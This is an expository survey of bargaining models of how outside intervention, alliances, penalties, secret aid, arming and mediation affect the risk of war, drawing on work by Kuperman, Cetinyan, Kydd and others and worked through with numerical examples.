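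The *deterrence surplus* is what the two allies save by avoiding the challenge. In the example, B could expect only 0.53 of the valley's value without an ally and keeps all of it with one, so the surplus is 0.47. Of that, 0.17 is the average cost of the wars that no longer happen, and the other 0.30 is what A would have gained.

The promise of aid has to be large enough to prevent war. In this example, full support removes the risk of war. With aid of only 0.2, A still threatens B, but B fights two times in three instead of one time in three.

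If A's cost of fighting were 0.2 instead of 0.4, A would gain from even a certain war, and no amount of aid would stop it. Aid would only lead B to fight wars that cost it more than they were worth, and T would bear part of the cost. Benson and colleagues prove that two countries in this position won't promise each other anything. But if aid also improves B's chance of winning, the promise can deter A by pushing A's chance of winning below its cost of fighting. Even when the promise can't deter A, the two may form an alliance if the aid is worth more on the battlefield than it costs the sender.

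When an alliance can protect only one of the two countries, the protected one offers the other favourable terms in return for its help. Benson and colleagues interpret the Franco-Russian alliance of 1893 this way. Russia thought that even a nominal alliance would keep Germany from attacking it, but neither ally expected the treaty to make France as safe as Russia. France therefore held out for specific promises, and Russia committed 700,000 to 800,000 troops, about half of its forces. This would explain why the terms favoured France, although France seemed to need the alliance more.

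The model assumes that everyone believes the promise. Benson and colleagues defend this as the hard case for their argument, because allies have most reason to worry about reckless partners when support is certain. The model also assumes that A can't reduce its demand, which is more restrictive. If A could, aid of 0.4 would no longer deter it in the example. A would demand a fifth of the valley instead of half, and B would fight 50% of the time, compared with 17% if B had no ally. Only aid above about 0.51 would stop A from demanding anything. The deterrence surplus is therefore most plausible when the challenger faces an all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to invade.

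### Peace on bad terms

A threat that prevents war also protects the terms on which the sides settle, and those terms may be unjust. In the last example, if B rightfully owns the whole valley, the alliance saves B from extortion. But if A has a fair claim to half of it, the alliance lets B ignore that claim.

Even a penalty that falls equally on both sides can favour one of them. In the illustration, a penalty of 0.1 on each side leaves A's demand at 0.65, but A gains 0.05 on average and B loses 0.025. B loses because it benefited from the option to fight when its cost was low, and the penalty makes that option less valuable.

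Fey and Ramsay show that this problem is quite general. If peace is certain, B must expect the same terms whether its cost of fighting is high or low, because a B that got worse terms could pretend to be the kind that got better ones. The B that cares most about the valley, and so has the lowest relative cost of fighting, loses most from guaranteed peace. For example, with penalties of 0.15 on each side, war never happens and every B gets 0.35. Without the penalties, a B with almost no cost of fighting would refuse A's demand and expect nearly 0.5 from the war.

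War doesn't reliably produce fair outcomes either, because it rewards the stronger army. A B that gains from being able to fight may have no better claim than a B that doesn't. T can also correct some of the unfairness by choosing how to divide the penalty. If A bears between 0.125 and 0.15 of the 0.2 penalty and B bears the rest, both sides do better on average than without a threat.

T can do better still if A's demand determines which side it punishes. Suppose T announces that A's fair share is 0.55. A alone bears the penalty of 0.2 if the two fight after A demands more than that, and B alone bears it if they fight because B refused a demand of 0.55 or less. Every kind of B will accept 0.55 under this rule, and A can expect at most about 0.51 from demanding more. So A demands 0.55 and they never fight, although the penalty is no larger than before.

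The same rule would keep the peace if T set A's share anywhere from about 0.51 to 0.7. At the upper end, B would get less than A would have offered it without any threat, but would still have no reason to fight.

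## The case that expected intervention encourages fighting

Outsiders who punish one side of a war often help the other. An embargo on a government can cut off its army's fuel, and air strikes on that army destroy forces the rebels would otherwise have to fight. A weak group that expects such help may start a fight it would otherwise avoid. Kuperman, in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, argues more generally that the promise to protect civilians from mass killing causes some of the killing that outsiders meant to prevent.

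### Rebellion as an insured risk

Kuperman starts from the observation that most mass killing, unlike the Holocaust, has been retaliation by a state against a group some of whose members had taken up arms. He cites a count by Harff and Gurr in which the victims had challenged the state's authority in at least 30 of 44 episodes between 1943 and 1988. Yet rebellion is rare even among groups with serious grievances. Of 268 disadvantaged ethnic or communal groups in 1995, only 22 were fighting at the level of a medium-sized guerrilla campaign or above. Most vulnerable groups seem to understand the danger, so the puzzle is why a few defy a state that could destroy them.

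Kuperman argues that some groups rebel because they expect outsiders to rescue them. After the Cold War, powerful states increasingly accepted a duty to protect people from their own governments, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly endorsed it under the name *Responsibility to Protect*. By Kuperman's count, interveners sent troops to protect civilians in 20 countries between 1990 and the mid-2000s. He also counts condemnation, sanctions and the recognition of a breakaway state as intervention if the main motive is humanitarian. For a group weighing rebellion, the prospect of intervention works like insurance. It produces *moral hazard*, meaning that the group takes greater risks because someone else will bear part of the loss.

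Like insurance, expected intervention can encourage both irresponsibility and fraud. A driver insured against theft may irresponsibly park on a cheaper, less secure street. If the policy pays more than the car would sell for, the driver may even commit fraud by arranging the theft. Kuperman thinks rebels do both. Some take up arms knowing that the state may massacre their people, because they expect outsiders to deter or stop the massacre. Others attack officials to provoke reprisals against their own civilians, because they can't win without the intervention that would follow. Kuperman (2007), in *Mitigating the Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, points out that intervention often brings a group more autonomy from the state. The group can therefore end up with more than it had before the reprisals, which gives it a reason to provoke them.

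In Kuperman's account, intervention sometimes gives rebels what they wanted, but it usually comes too late or is too weak to protect civilians. *Interventions and Conflict Incentives* (2009) adds that rebels may expose civilians to excessive risk without taking excessive risk themselves.

In a hypothetical example, a group values its present position at 0.3 and independence at 1. A rebellion has a one-in-five chance of success if outsiders stay away and a four-in-five chance if they intervene. Reprisals reduce the group's payoff by 0.3 whether or not outsiders intervene. Rebellion is then worth −0.1 without intervention and 0.5 with it, so the group as a whole gains by rebelling only if the chance of intervention is above two-thirds. Leaders who suffer only a third of the reprisals get 0.1 without intervention and 0.7 with it, so they gain if the chance is above one-third. If the chance is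 one-half, the leaders rebel even though this leaves the group worse off on average.

A rebellion that looks suicidal could have other explanations. The rebels may not believe the state's threats, may expect a massacre whatever they do, may think they can win alone, or may not be acting as a single rational agent. Kuperman rejects the first three for Bosnia and Kosovo, and concludes that the expectation of intervention explains the rebellions there. Counts of past massacres can't settle this, because they show only that states often kill after a rebellion, not what the rebels hoped for. Kuperman also accepts that many rebellions start without any hope of intervention, that interventions have saved thousands of lives, and that the prospect of one may have deterred other violence.

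### What a rescue does to the risk of war

The model of a single demand from the previous section can represent Kuperman's argument. A rescue worth s to B is a penalty with a minus sign, so kB becomes −s:

chance of war = (m − cA − kA + s) / (2m).

The table uses the same numbers as before: p = 0.5, m = 0.4 and cA = 0.1.

| What T will do if they fight | Chance of war | A's demand | A's average result | B's average result |
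|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.5% | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Rescue B (0.1) | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Rescue B (0.1) and penalize A (0.1) | 37.5% | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Rescue B (0.1) and penalize A (0.3) | 12.5% | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.55 |

When B expects to be rescued, every kind of B can hold out for 0.1 more than before, but A lowers its demand by only 0.05. A peaceful B would now give A less, so A loses less when B refuses and has less reason to lower its demand. Adding a penalty of 0.1 on A returns the risk of war to its original level, and a larger penalty reduces it below that level.

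So intervention on B's behalf raises the risk of war if it reduces B's losses by more than it adds to A's. Two interventions that both favour the rebels can therefore have opposite effects. A food convoy to a besieged town raises the risk because it reduces the rebels' losses and adds little to the government's. Freezing the ruling family's bank accounts lowers the risk because nearly all of its effect is on the government. Kuperman would still help civilians but protect the rebels less, by handing out food, shelter and medical care in camps far from the fighting and searching the camps for weapons.

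*Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* uses a model in which the two sides also decide how heavily to arm, and similarly finds that interventions that make war less destructive for everyone raise the probability of conflict. In the formula above, relief worth 0.05 to each side also raises the risk to 50%, just as a rescue worth 0.1 to B does. In the paper's model, making weapons more expensive also makes destructive wars more likely.

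A large enough rescue can leave no peaceful deal that both sides prefer to war. If A loses 0.1 and B loses 0.05 by fighting, but fighting also brings B aid from T worth 0.2, the two together gain 0.05 by going to war.

The problem is that T pays only if there is a war. If T instead gave B the same 0.1 for keeping the peace, the risk would fall to 25%, half of what it is with wartime aid. A would take some of this money by raising its demand from 0.65 to 0.70. Paying A to keep the peace would reduce the risk just as much, and A would demand only 0.60. Similarly, one of Kuperman's proposals is that outsiders use aid, trade and membership of international institutions to persuade governments to address the grievances of groups that have *not* taken up arms. He complains that intervention has rewarded militants and largely ignored pacifists.

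Benson and colleagues describe alliances in which aid to B kept A from threatening B, because A had to choose between a fixed threat and none. Here A can reduce its demand a little and accept a somewhat higher risk. Kuperman's cases differ even more from an alliance, because the side with the insurance is also the one trying to change the existing arrangement.

### Striking early and provoking reprisals

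Governments also respond to the prospect of intervention, and Kuperman thinks they may do so in either of two ways. Some keep their violence below the level that would bring outsiders in, and blame militias for the violence that does occur. Others become more violent, to destroy the rebellion before anyone can stop them.

A government will choose the second course if the extra losses from a quick and brutal campaign are smaller than the expected penalty it avoids. If a slow campaign would bring a penalty of 0.2 half the time, the expected penalty is 0.1. A fast campaign that adds losses of 0.05 but ends before T can react is then the better choice, and raising the penalty to 0.4 makes speed even more attractive. T can change this only if it can act quickly or chooses penalties that it can still impose after the war.

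The promise of help can also start a war that nobody was planning. Suppose A would win with probability 0.7 today, but only 0.4 after T's troops reach B next year, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. An attack today is worth 0.6 to A. After the troops arrive, B will never accept a division that gives A more than 0.5. B would promise A 0.6 to avoid the attack, but it would have no reason to keep that promise later. A therefore attacks now, unless B can hand over enough before the troops arrive to make up the difference. This is Fearon's problem of a shift in power, except that T causes the shift.

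T could avoid this by sending the troops before announcing their purpose. Kuperman similarly recommends that outsiders not pressure a government to give up power or territory unless they have first deployed a force that can stop the backlash. He argues that a weak force may be worse than none, because people who trust it lower their guard. In Rwanda and Srebrenica, the peacekeepers withdrew when the killing began.

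*Dynamics of Civil War Under the Threat of Third-Party Intervention* (Şafak, 2014) models a regional elite that demands a larger share of some resource and rebels. The government then chooses how violently to suppress the rebellion. If the violence exceeds a certain level, an outsider punishes the government and compensates the region for its losses. The government uses more violence against larger demands, so the elite can provoke intervention by demanding more, and it does so whenever it expects to gain enough from the intervention. When the elite and the government are uncertain about the outsider's preferences, a more generous settlement from the outsider raises both the demand and the level of violence.

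Grigorian, whose argument Şafak reviews, thinks that a government facing a public threat of intervention should foresee the consequences of a crackdown and refuse to be provoked into one. This holds as long as restraint harms the government less than a crackdown and the resulting penalty would. If a crackdown does the government 0.1 of harm and brings a penalty of 0.2, the government will tolerate raids that do it less than 0.3 of harm. A larger penalty raises that threshold, but rebels who can do enough damage to exceed it can still provoke a crackdown.

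Nzelibe, whom Şafak also discusses, argues that a government may be unable to tell rebels from civilians and so have to choose between indiscriminate violence and giving in. Kuperman offers several more reasons why the prospect of intervention might trigger a rebellion without deterring the reprisals. The two sides may judge the odds differently, and each may believe what it wants to believe. Each may see a compromise as a loss, and people often gamble to avoid losses. The leaders may gain personally from refusing to compromise. The government may want to make an example of one group to discourage others, or it may simply lash out. All of these reasons are plausible, but there are so many that it is hard to use the argument to predict which governments will be provoked and which will hold back.

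### Whether the problem is really moral hazard

Some critics think the insurance analogy is wrong. In economic theory, moral hazard comes from *hidden action*. An insurer can't see how carelessly a driver parks. If it could, it would exclude careless parking from the policy. But a rebellion happens in full view, so outsiders could announce that they won't help groups that start wars.

This objection is a better reason to change the name than to doubt the danger. In the rescue calculation, T can see everything B does, yet the risk of war still rises from 37.5% to 50% because T helps B regardless of the reason for the fighting. Rowlands and Carment, whose work Kuperman and Şafak both draw on, give two reasons why outsiders may be unable to attach conditions to their help. Outsiders often depend on what the parties show them to judge who is responsible. Even when they know, they may not be able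 to protect civilians without also helping the rebels who put those civilians in danger.

The first of these is a kind of hidden action after all. An outsider can see that there is a rebellion but may not know who fired first in a particular village or whether someone staged the incident for the cameras. So the insurance analogy fits fraud better than open rebellion. Observers on the ground can expose a staged incident, but they can do nothing about a foreign government that knows the facts and feels compelled to help anyway.

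In *Some Caution, Please*, Bílková proposes keeping the concept but redefining it to suit humanitarian intervention. One of the added variables is the probability of genocidal violence. This seems important because a group that is likely to face a massacre whatever it does isn't being reckless when it rebels. In the earlier example with invented numbers, if submission were worth 0 instead of 0.3, rebellion would be the better choice once the chance of intervention passed one in six.

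Foreign encouragement may also be deliberate. Grigorian argues that this shouldn't count as moral hazard, because moral hazard requires the rebels to do something the outsider doesn't want. *External Intervention, Identity, and Civil War* (Sambanis, Skaperdas and Wohlforth 2017) presents a model in which a rebellion can't happen without foreign intervention, which helps cause civil war in combination with other factors, chiefly people's identification with their ethnic group. The paper also reports statistical evidence that external interventions cause escalation. This supports the claim that outside help encourages fighting, but a patron that arms rebels because it wants a war is a different problem from a rescuer whose good intentions backfire, and needs a different solution.

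### When staying out causes the war

*Interventions and Conflict Incentives* defends the term moral hazard but argues for an opposite danger, which it calls the *insufficient deterrence* problem: a strong side may attack because it is confident that nobody will help the victim. The best policy therefore depends on the dispute.

The earlier example of a pivot between two rivals shows this if we change A's strength. T's help for B still lowers A's chance of winning by 0.4, and T has to keep A's expected chance between 0.4 and 0.6 to prevent either side from attacking.

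| A's chance of winning if T stays out | How often T must be expected to help B | What causes a war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No more than 25% of the time | A firm promise to help |
| 0.7 | Between 25% and 75% of the time | A firm promise or a firm refusal |
| 0.9 | At least 75% of the time | A firm refusal |

Kuperman's warning applies to the first row, where B would have kept the peace if it had expected no help. In the last row, deterrence is insufficient. The middle row is the earlier example. Because of cases like it, *Interventions and Conflict Incentives* suggests that intervening at random may be the best policy.

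Random intervention works only if both sides roughly agree on the odds, though. If A in the middle row thinks there is a 20% chance that T will help B, while B thinks it is 80%, each expects to get 0.52 from a war. That is more than the half it already has, so each wants to attack, even though the average of their guesses is exactly in the middle of the safe range. T would also have to be willing to let a massacre go ahead if the random draw came out against intervening.

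T also cannot solve the problem of the last row by promising to help everyone. Kuperman counts major civil violence in at least 16 places during the 1990s. He estimates that intervening in all of them would have required hundreds of thousands of troops at once, far more than the world could deploy. Each intervention would also have led other groups to expect intervention.

*Interventions and Conflict Incentives* identifies two further policies that can make wars more common even though they reduce the harm from wars that would have happened anyway. One is aid after the war, which, like a rescue, reduces what each side loses by fighting. The other is siding with the winner, which can end a war sooner but rewards a surprise attack. In the earlier surprise-attack example, whichever side struck first won with probability 0.65. If T then joins the side that is ahead and raises this to 0.8, A will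 give up its chance to strike first only for a share of at least 0.7, and B will give up its own only if A's share is no more than 0.3. The gap between their demands grows from 0.1 to 0.4.

### Penalties for killing civilians

T can try to affect how the two sides fight as well as whether they do. Kydd (2022), in *Penalizing Atrocities*, asks whether a limited intervention could have reduced the death toll of the Syrian civil war, which began in 2011 and killed more than 400,000 civilians. Kydd distinguishes two approaches. Outsiders can build up the weaker side until both sides see that they can't win, or they can penalize the killing of civilians and reduce what a side gains from it. An earlier version of the argument, *Subsidizing Rebels, Taxing Atrocities* (Kydd 2017), calls the first approach a subsidy and the second a tax.

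A balance of power sounds like a recipe for a settlement, but Kydd finds that strengthening the weaker side can lead to *more* atrocities. A simple contest, with a formula and numbers that are illustrative and not Kydd's, shows one way this could happen. The regime's army has a strength of 1 and the rebels have a strength of b. By killing civilians, the regime deprives the rebels of recruits and supplies, which is worth an extra v of strength to it. It wins with probability

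(1 + v) / (1 + v + b).

Victory is worth 1 to the regime, and each unit of killing costs it h. A little more killing raises its chance of winning by b/(1 + v + b)² per unit. It keeps killing until that gain has fallen to h, which gives

v = √(b/h) − 1 − b,

or no killing at all if this is negative.

| Rebels' strength | Killing if h = 0.1 | Regime's chance of winning if h = 0.1 | Killing if h = 0.2 |
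|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 80% | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 70% | 0.22 |
| 1.6 | 1.4 | 60% | 0.23 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 0.04 |

A regime that is winning easily has little to gain from more killing. In a close war, a small advantage can decide the outcome, so the regime kills more to get it. When h is 0.1, the killing starts to fall only once the rebels are stronger than the regime.

If T arms rebels, raising their strength from 0.4 to 0.9, their chance of winning rises from 20% to 30%, but the killing nearly doubles. If T instead makes killing twice as damaging to the regime, the killing almost stops. The rebels' chance still rises to 28%, because the regime can rely less on killing to win. These better odds could encourage rebellion, so penalties on atrocities don't remove the moral hazard entirely.

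If third parties threaten to punish only massacres of civilians, a regime can avoid punishment by fighting rebels without massacring civilians. Rebels who start a war then get no protection from an ordinary military campaign. Kuperman's main reform follows similar logic. He proposes that third parties not intervene on behalf of rebels unless the state's retaliation is "grossly disproportionate." He thinks this would encourage restraint on both sides, though he concedes that protecting states from rebellion could entrench oppressive regimes and leave fewer peoples able to win independence.

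Under the reform, rebels who can't win alone would need the retaliation against them to be grossly disproportionate before outsiders intervened, which gives fraudulent rebels a reason to provoke it. They have less reason to do so if the punishment falls on commanders and does little to help the rebels.

Kydd and Straus (2013), in *The Road to Hell?*, model the dispute between those who think a credible threat of intervention deters atrocities and those who think it encourages rebellions. They find that the harm the critics describe can be limited if the third party is relatively neutral and decision makers face other costs besides the intervention itself. In the rescue calculation, a neutral third party keeps s small, and the additional costs make kA larger. Kydd and Straus conclude that if institutions are designed to meet these conditions, stronger commitments to stop atrocities would lower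 the expected level of atrocities.

Kuperman doubts that the threat of prosecution deters massacres. Leaders who order them often believe that a rebellion threatens the state and their own lives, so the possibility of prison is unlikely to stop them. An indictment that rules out amnesty also prevents outsiders from offering it in return for an end to the killing. He would sometimes offer oppressive rulers money, asylum and immunity if they step down, although he admits that this could encourage later rulers to commit the same crimes.

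How much his doubt matters depends on what the rulers have at stake. In the contest above, a penalty of 0.25 per unit of killing is enough to prevent all killing, however strong the rebels are. If the rulers value victory twice as much because defeat would mean their death, the penalty has to be 0.5.

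## The case that the parties adjust and the risk of war barely falls

Kuperman's rebels expect outside help, but their government can expect it too, and can offer them more to keep the peace. Cetinyan (2002), in *Ethnic Bargaining in the Shadow of Third-Party Intervention*, argues that outside help therefore barely changes the likelihood of rebellion. Weak ethnic groups rebel against their governments about as often as strong ones, which Cetinyan attributes to states demanding more from weak groups than from strong ones. On this account, a group's strength, including any help from abroad, affects how well the state treats it but not how often it rebels.

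### Why open help changes only the terms

Suppose A and B would each lose 0.1 by fighting over the river valley, and each would have a 0.5 chance of winning. A demands 0.6, the most B will accept. T then publicly promises B troops that would cut A's chance of winning to 0.3. B will now reject any demand above 0.4, so A demands 0.4. B is 0.2 better off, but there is no war with or without the promise.

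The same thing happens when A doesn't know B's cost of fighting, because the penalty model's formula for the risk of war doesn't contain p. With that model's numbers, T's troops reduce A's demand from 0.65 to 0.45, but the risk of war stays at 37.5%.

The troops take 0.2 from what A can expect in a war and give the same 0.2 to B. A and B together still lose as much by fighting as before, so A has just as much reason to avoid a refusal. A rescue made war more likely because it reduces their combined loss. Kuperman and Cetinyan can both be right, but about different kinds of help. Real interventions often mix the two. An air force that bombs A's tanks changes the odds, and the field hospitals that come with it reduce B's losses.

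Cetinyan's result also holds only if the parties can adjust their terms. In the example of the pivot between two rivals, each rival held half the valley and could change that only by attacking, so T's choice decided whether one of them attacked. If they could have redrawn the border, A, with its 70% chance of winning, could have taken between 0.6 and 0.8 of the valley, and both sides would have preferred that to war, whatever T did. A government can often adjust a minority's taxes or schools this finely, but a dispute over a capital city leaves less room for adjustment.

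Cetinyan reports support for the model in Minorities at Risk, a data set on ethnic minorities and their conflicts with governments. The model predicts, among other things, that how badly a state treats a group is unrelated to how much foreign intervention there is on the group's behalf. Such a prediction is hard to test, because the data would also show no relation if they measured outside help badly, or if help deterred about as many rebellions as it encouraged.

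### When A doesn't know about the help

Secret help can cause a war even when A suspects it. Suppose both costs are 0.1 again, and there is an even chance that B has a secret promise of help that would cut A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.2. A knows these odds but not whether B has the promise.

B will accept a demand of 0.6 if it has no help, but no more than 0.3 if it does. If A demands 0.3, B always accepts and A gets 0.3. If A demands 0.6, it gets 0.6 half the time. The other half, B has help and fights, which leaves A with 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. A's average from demanding 0.6 is therefore 0.35, which is more than 0.3, so A demands 0.6 and there is a war half the time.

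If T announced its decision, A would demand 0.3 from a B with help and 0.6 from a B without it, and they would never fight. A would get 0.45 on average. B would get the same as under secrecy, 0.7 with help and 0.4 without, so it has nothing to gain by revealing its ally. A couldn't trust B's word anyway, because a B without help would gain 0.3 by pretending to have it, so T would have to be the one to tell A.

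A higher chance of help can raise or lower the risk of war. With these numbers, A risks war only if the chance of help is below 60%, and in that range the risk of war rises with the chance of help. Above 60%, A demands 0.3 and the risk drops to zero.

In *Transborder Ethnic Kin and Civil War*, Cederman, Gleditsch and colleagues (2013) found a somewhat similar pattern among ethnic groups with kin across a border. Conflict was more likely when the kin group was medium-sized, and large kin groups reduced the risk if they controlled their own state. This would make sense if governments risk conflict when foreign support is doubtful and make concessions when it is nearly certain. The size of a kin group is only a rough guide to whether help will come, but the pattern is some evidence against the claim that access to outside help doesn't affect the likelihood of rebellion.

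### When B can arm in secret

B can also buy its own weapons, and the intervention it expects affects whether they are worth buying. *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* adds this choice to the game in which A makes a single demand. A is a government or a regional power, and B is a rebel group or a state that challenges it. The game has three steps:

1. B pays to arm or stays weak, and A can't see which.
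2. A demands a share of the prize.
3. B accepts or fights.

An armed B is more likely to win, but a war against it also destroys more. The paper treats each intervention by T as a change to one of the game's numbers, not as a move by a player, and works out how A and B respond if both expect it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A and B dispute a valley worth 1, and that arming costs B 0.05. If B is armed, it would win a war 40% of the time and the war would destroy 0.3 of the valley's value, so B expects 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 from fighting. If B is unarmed, it would win 20% of the time and the war would destroy 0.1, so B expects 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. A can make a mild demand of 0.72, which B always accepts, or a harsh demand of 0.82, which B accepts only if it is unarmed.

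Each side has to be unpredictable. If A were sure that B was armed, it would make the mild demand, and B would do better to save the money it would spend on arms and get the same terms. But if A were sure that B was unarmed, it would make the harsh demand, and B would do better to arm and fight.

Let a be the cost of arming and D the loss from a war against an armed B, here 0.3. Let G be the amount that arming adds to what B can expect from a war, here 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10. By making the harsh demand instead of the mild one, A gains G if B is unarmed and loses D if B is armed. The two balance when

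chance that B is armed = G / (D + G).

Weapons improve B's result only when A makes the harsh demand, and then by G. That is just worth the cost when

chance of a harsh demand = a / G.

War breaks out when an armed B meets a harsh demand, so

chance of war = a / (D + G).

In the example, B arms 25% of the time, A makes the harsh demand 50% of the time, and they fight in 12.5% of disputes.

Governments presumably don't decide at random whether to arm. According to the paper, the same frequencies can arise without randomizing if each side is slightly unsure what the other stands to gain, or if B invests in military technology that may or may not work.

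### What each intervention does

The table changes one thing at a time.

| What T changes | How often B arms | How often A is harsh | Chance of war | B's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.23 |
| Any war destroys 0.05 less | 31% | 45% | 13.9% | 0.25 |
| An unarmed B wins 25% of the time | 15% | 91% | 14.1% | 0.23 |
| An armed B wins 45% of the time | 31% | 37% | 11.5% | 0.27 |
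| Arming costs 0.08 | 25% | 80% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Arming costs 0.02 | 25% | 20% | 5% | 0.26 |

The second row could represent money for rebuilding after the war. A has less to lose from provoking an armed B, so B must be more likely to be armed before A hesitates. Weapons are also worth more to B, because more of the valley survives the fighting. A becomes slightly milder in response, but not enough to offset the extra weapons. The paper suggests that aid on the scale Rwanda received encouraged rebels elsewhere to arm over the following 15 years. It gives no data for this, and there could be other reasons why civil wars became more destructive in those years.

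Protecting an unarmed B makes it arm less often, as T would hope, but also makes war more likely. Weapons then add little to what B could get without them, so B buys them only if it expects a harsh demand nearly every time.

Other kinds of help work best when B has weapons. Military advisers, for instance, can do more for a well-equipped force than for a poorly equipped one. Such help leads B to arm more often, but it makes A so much milder that war becomes rarer. The paper's examples are the American advisory missions of the 1950s and more recent support for the Kurds in Iraq.

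Cetinyan's result nearly holds in this model. If T raises B's chance of winning by five percentage points whether or not B is armed, the risk of war rises from 12.5% to 12.8%. It wouldn't change if both kinds of war were equally destructive.

### Why more expensive weapons bring more war

When weapons cost more, B ends up arming as often as before, and A becomes harsher. B might arm less at first, but A would then meet fewer armed opponents and make harsh demands more often, which would make weapons worth buying again. When the cost of arming rises from 0.05 to 0.08, the risk of war rises from 12.5% to 20%. All of these are destructive wars, because an unarmed B never fights in this model.

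The effect reverses once arming costs B more than B can gain from it, which is 0.10 here. A then knows that B will never arm, so they settle. An embargo that raises the cost to 0.09 nearly doubles the original risk of war, but one that raises it to 0.11 eliminates the risk.

By the same logic, cheaper weapons make war less likely, and the paper describes Taiwan's discounted purchases of American arms as promoting peace. Taiwan is an odd example because the argument depends on A being unable to see what B has bought, and Taiwan's purchases were reported in a newspaper, which the paper cites.

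### Why the expected loss stays the same

A can always secure 0.72 by making the mild demand. B can always secure 0.28 − 0.05 = 0.23 by arming, whatever A demands. On average each gets exactly these amounts, 0.95 in total, so together they lose 0.05. This equals what B gives up by arming, but B arms only a quarter of the time, so arming accounts for a quarter of the loss and the wars account for the rest.

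If T now pays for rebuilding, each war does less damage, but there are more wars and B spends more on weapons. The total loss is still 0.05. T has spent its money, B is 0.02 better off and A is 0.02 worse off. Changing either side's chance of winning also doesn't change the total loss, and at most moves some of it from one side to the other. The paper concludes that the natural ways of carrying out the Responsibility to Protect are largely self-defeating.

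This total covers only A and B. It leaves out spillover costs, so T can gain from making war rarer even if the belligerents don't. It also leaves out any harm to civilians that neither side's leaders take into account, which is the concern of the Responsibility to Protect. Both omissions make the interventions that raise the risk of war look better than they are.

Cheaper weapons do reduce the loss, and so do inspections. Suppose T has one chance in five of finding out whether B has armed, and tells both sides what it finds. When the inspection succeeds, A demands exactly as much as B will accept. When it fails, A makes the harsh demand less often than before. B still arms 25% of the time, but the risk of war drops from 12.5% to 7.5%. B still averages 0.23, so A receives the whole gain.

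If inspections succeed half the time, there is no war. If they succeed more often, B always arms, because A will usually see the weapons and concede more. There is still no war, but the cost of the weapons brings the total loss back to 0.05.

If B can buy any quantity of weapons, rather than having to choose between full armament and none, the average payoffs stay the same. The effects on the risk of war also carry over if costs and benefits rise in proportion to the quantity. For other cases, the paper relies on numerical checks of one family of functions.

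### Talks and mediators

Third parties also try to prevent wars by getting the two sides to talk. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) finds that this too can encourage arming. In its model, both sides can arm in secret, and then each demands a share of the valley. They fight if the demands add up to more than the whole valley, and settle otherwise.

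Suppose war destroys a fifth of the valley's value. Equally strong sides each win half the time, and an armed side beats an unarmed one three times in four. An armed side therefore expects 0.6 of the original value from fighting an unarmed side and 0.4 from fighting another armed one. Arming costs 0.06. Without talks, an armed side demands 0.6 and an unarmed side demands 0.4, so they fight only when both are armed. Each side arms 40% of the time, so war occurs in 16% of disputes.

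Now suppose the two sides meet before making their demands and tell each other whether they are armed. Talks can't always succeed, because if armed sides never fought each other, an unarmed side would claim to be armed. If two armed sides agreed on an equal split one time in nine, and the sides still armed as often as before, the risk of war would fall to about 14%.

Talks make arming safer, so each side arms more often. The prospect of fighting another armed side discourages arming. With these numbers, a side does equally well arming or not when arming brings a 40% chance of such a war. When fewer meetings between armed sides end in fighting, the chance stays at 40% only if more opponents are armed. Each side ends up arming 45% of the time, and the risk of war rises to 18%.

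A mediator can avoid this by asking each side in confidence whether it is armed and then proposing a division. In the example, when only one side is armed, the best mediator proposes a 0.6–0.4 split 90% of the time and an equal split otherwise. When both are armed, the mediator proposes an equal split 17.5% of the time and otherwise withdraws, and they fight. An armed side that receives an equal proposal can't tell whether its opponent is armed, so it is willing to accept. Unarmed sides do better than they would without the mediator, and armed sides get no more than they could by fighting. Each side then arms 36% of the time, and the risk of war is 11%.

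Meirowitz and colleagues prove that a mediator who cares only about the dispute at hand discourages arming as much as one who sets out to discourage it. This holds for mediators who have no inside information and can't pay or punish anyone.

However, the mediator's threat to quit must be credible. Gianluca Esposito, a Council of Europe official who took part in mediation connected with the Bosnian war, told the researchers that mediators understand the importance of this. The result still holds if there is a small chance that the two sides will go back to bargaining on their own, but not if the chance is large.

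An earlier draft under the same title, by Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2013), compared the size of government armies in civil conflicts between 1989 and 2003. The armies averaged about 274,000 troops where the sides negotiated directly and 124,000 where there was a mediator. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but governments with large armies may also find it easier to refuse a mediator.

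### Whether a penalty on fighting is different

Cetinyan's result doesn't cover a pure penalty on fighting. Unlike help that shifts the odds, such a penalty adds to A and B's combined losses in a war. If both sides know about the penalty, it can even prevent the wars that secret help causes. In the example of secret help, A would stop gambling if the penalties on the two sides totaled more than 0.1.

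A penalty also reduces the risk of war when B can arm in secret. The paper on militarization doesn't study this case directly, but it is easy to add. If T will take kA from A and kB from B whenever they fight, a harsh demand to an armed B costs A that much more, while the gain from weapons stays the same. So

chance of war = a / (D + G + kA + kB).

Penalties of 0.1 on each side reduce the risk of war from 12.5% to 8.3%, and B arms 17% of the time instead of 25%. As in the penalty model, only the total of the two penalties affects the risk, as long as the penalty on B is below 0.18, which is what an unarmed B can expect from a war. The penalty on B moves 0.1 from B's average result to A's, because B will now accept worse terms. The penalty on A changes neither side's average.

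A and B still lose 0.05 between them on average, because each war hurts them more, but T suffers the spillovers from a third fewer wars. The paper makes a similar point about investors, who may charge a government higher interest when its challenger turns out to be strong. If the government expects this, it has more reason to settle, even though the investors aren't trying to keep the peace.

In the penalty model, a large enough threat ended the risk of war. Here, it can do so only if B faces the penalty. A penalty on A alone never ends the risk, because if B never armed, A would always make the harsh demand, and B would then gain by arming. Halving the original risk takes a penalty of 0.4 on A, and halving it again takes another 0.8. A penalty on B ends the risk once it exceeds 0.23, which is what B can expect from a war after paying for its weapons. B then stays unarmed, and A can demand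 the whole valley without a fight.

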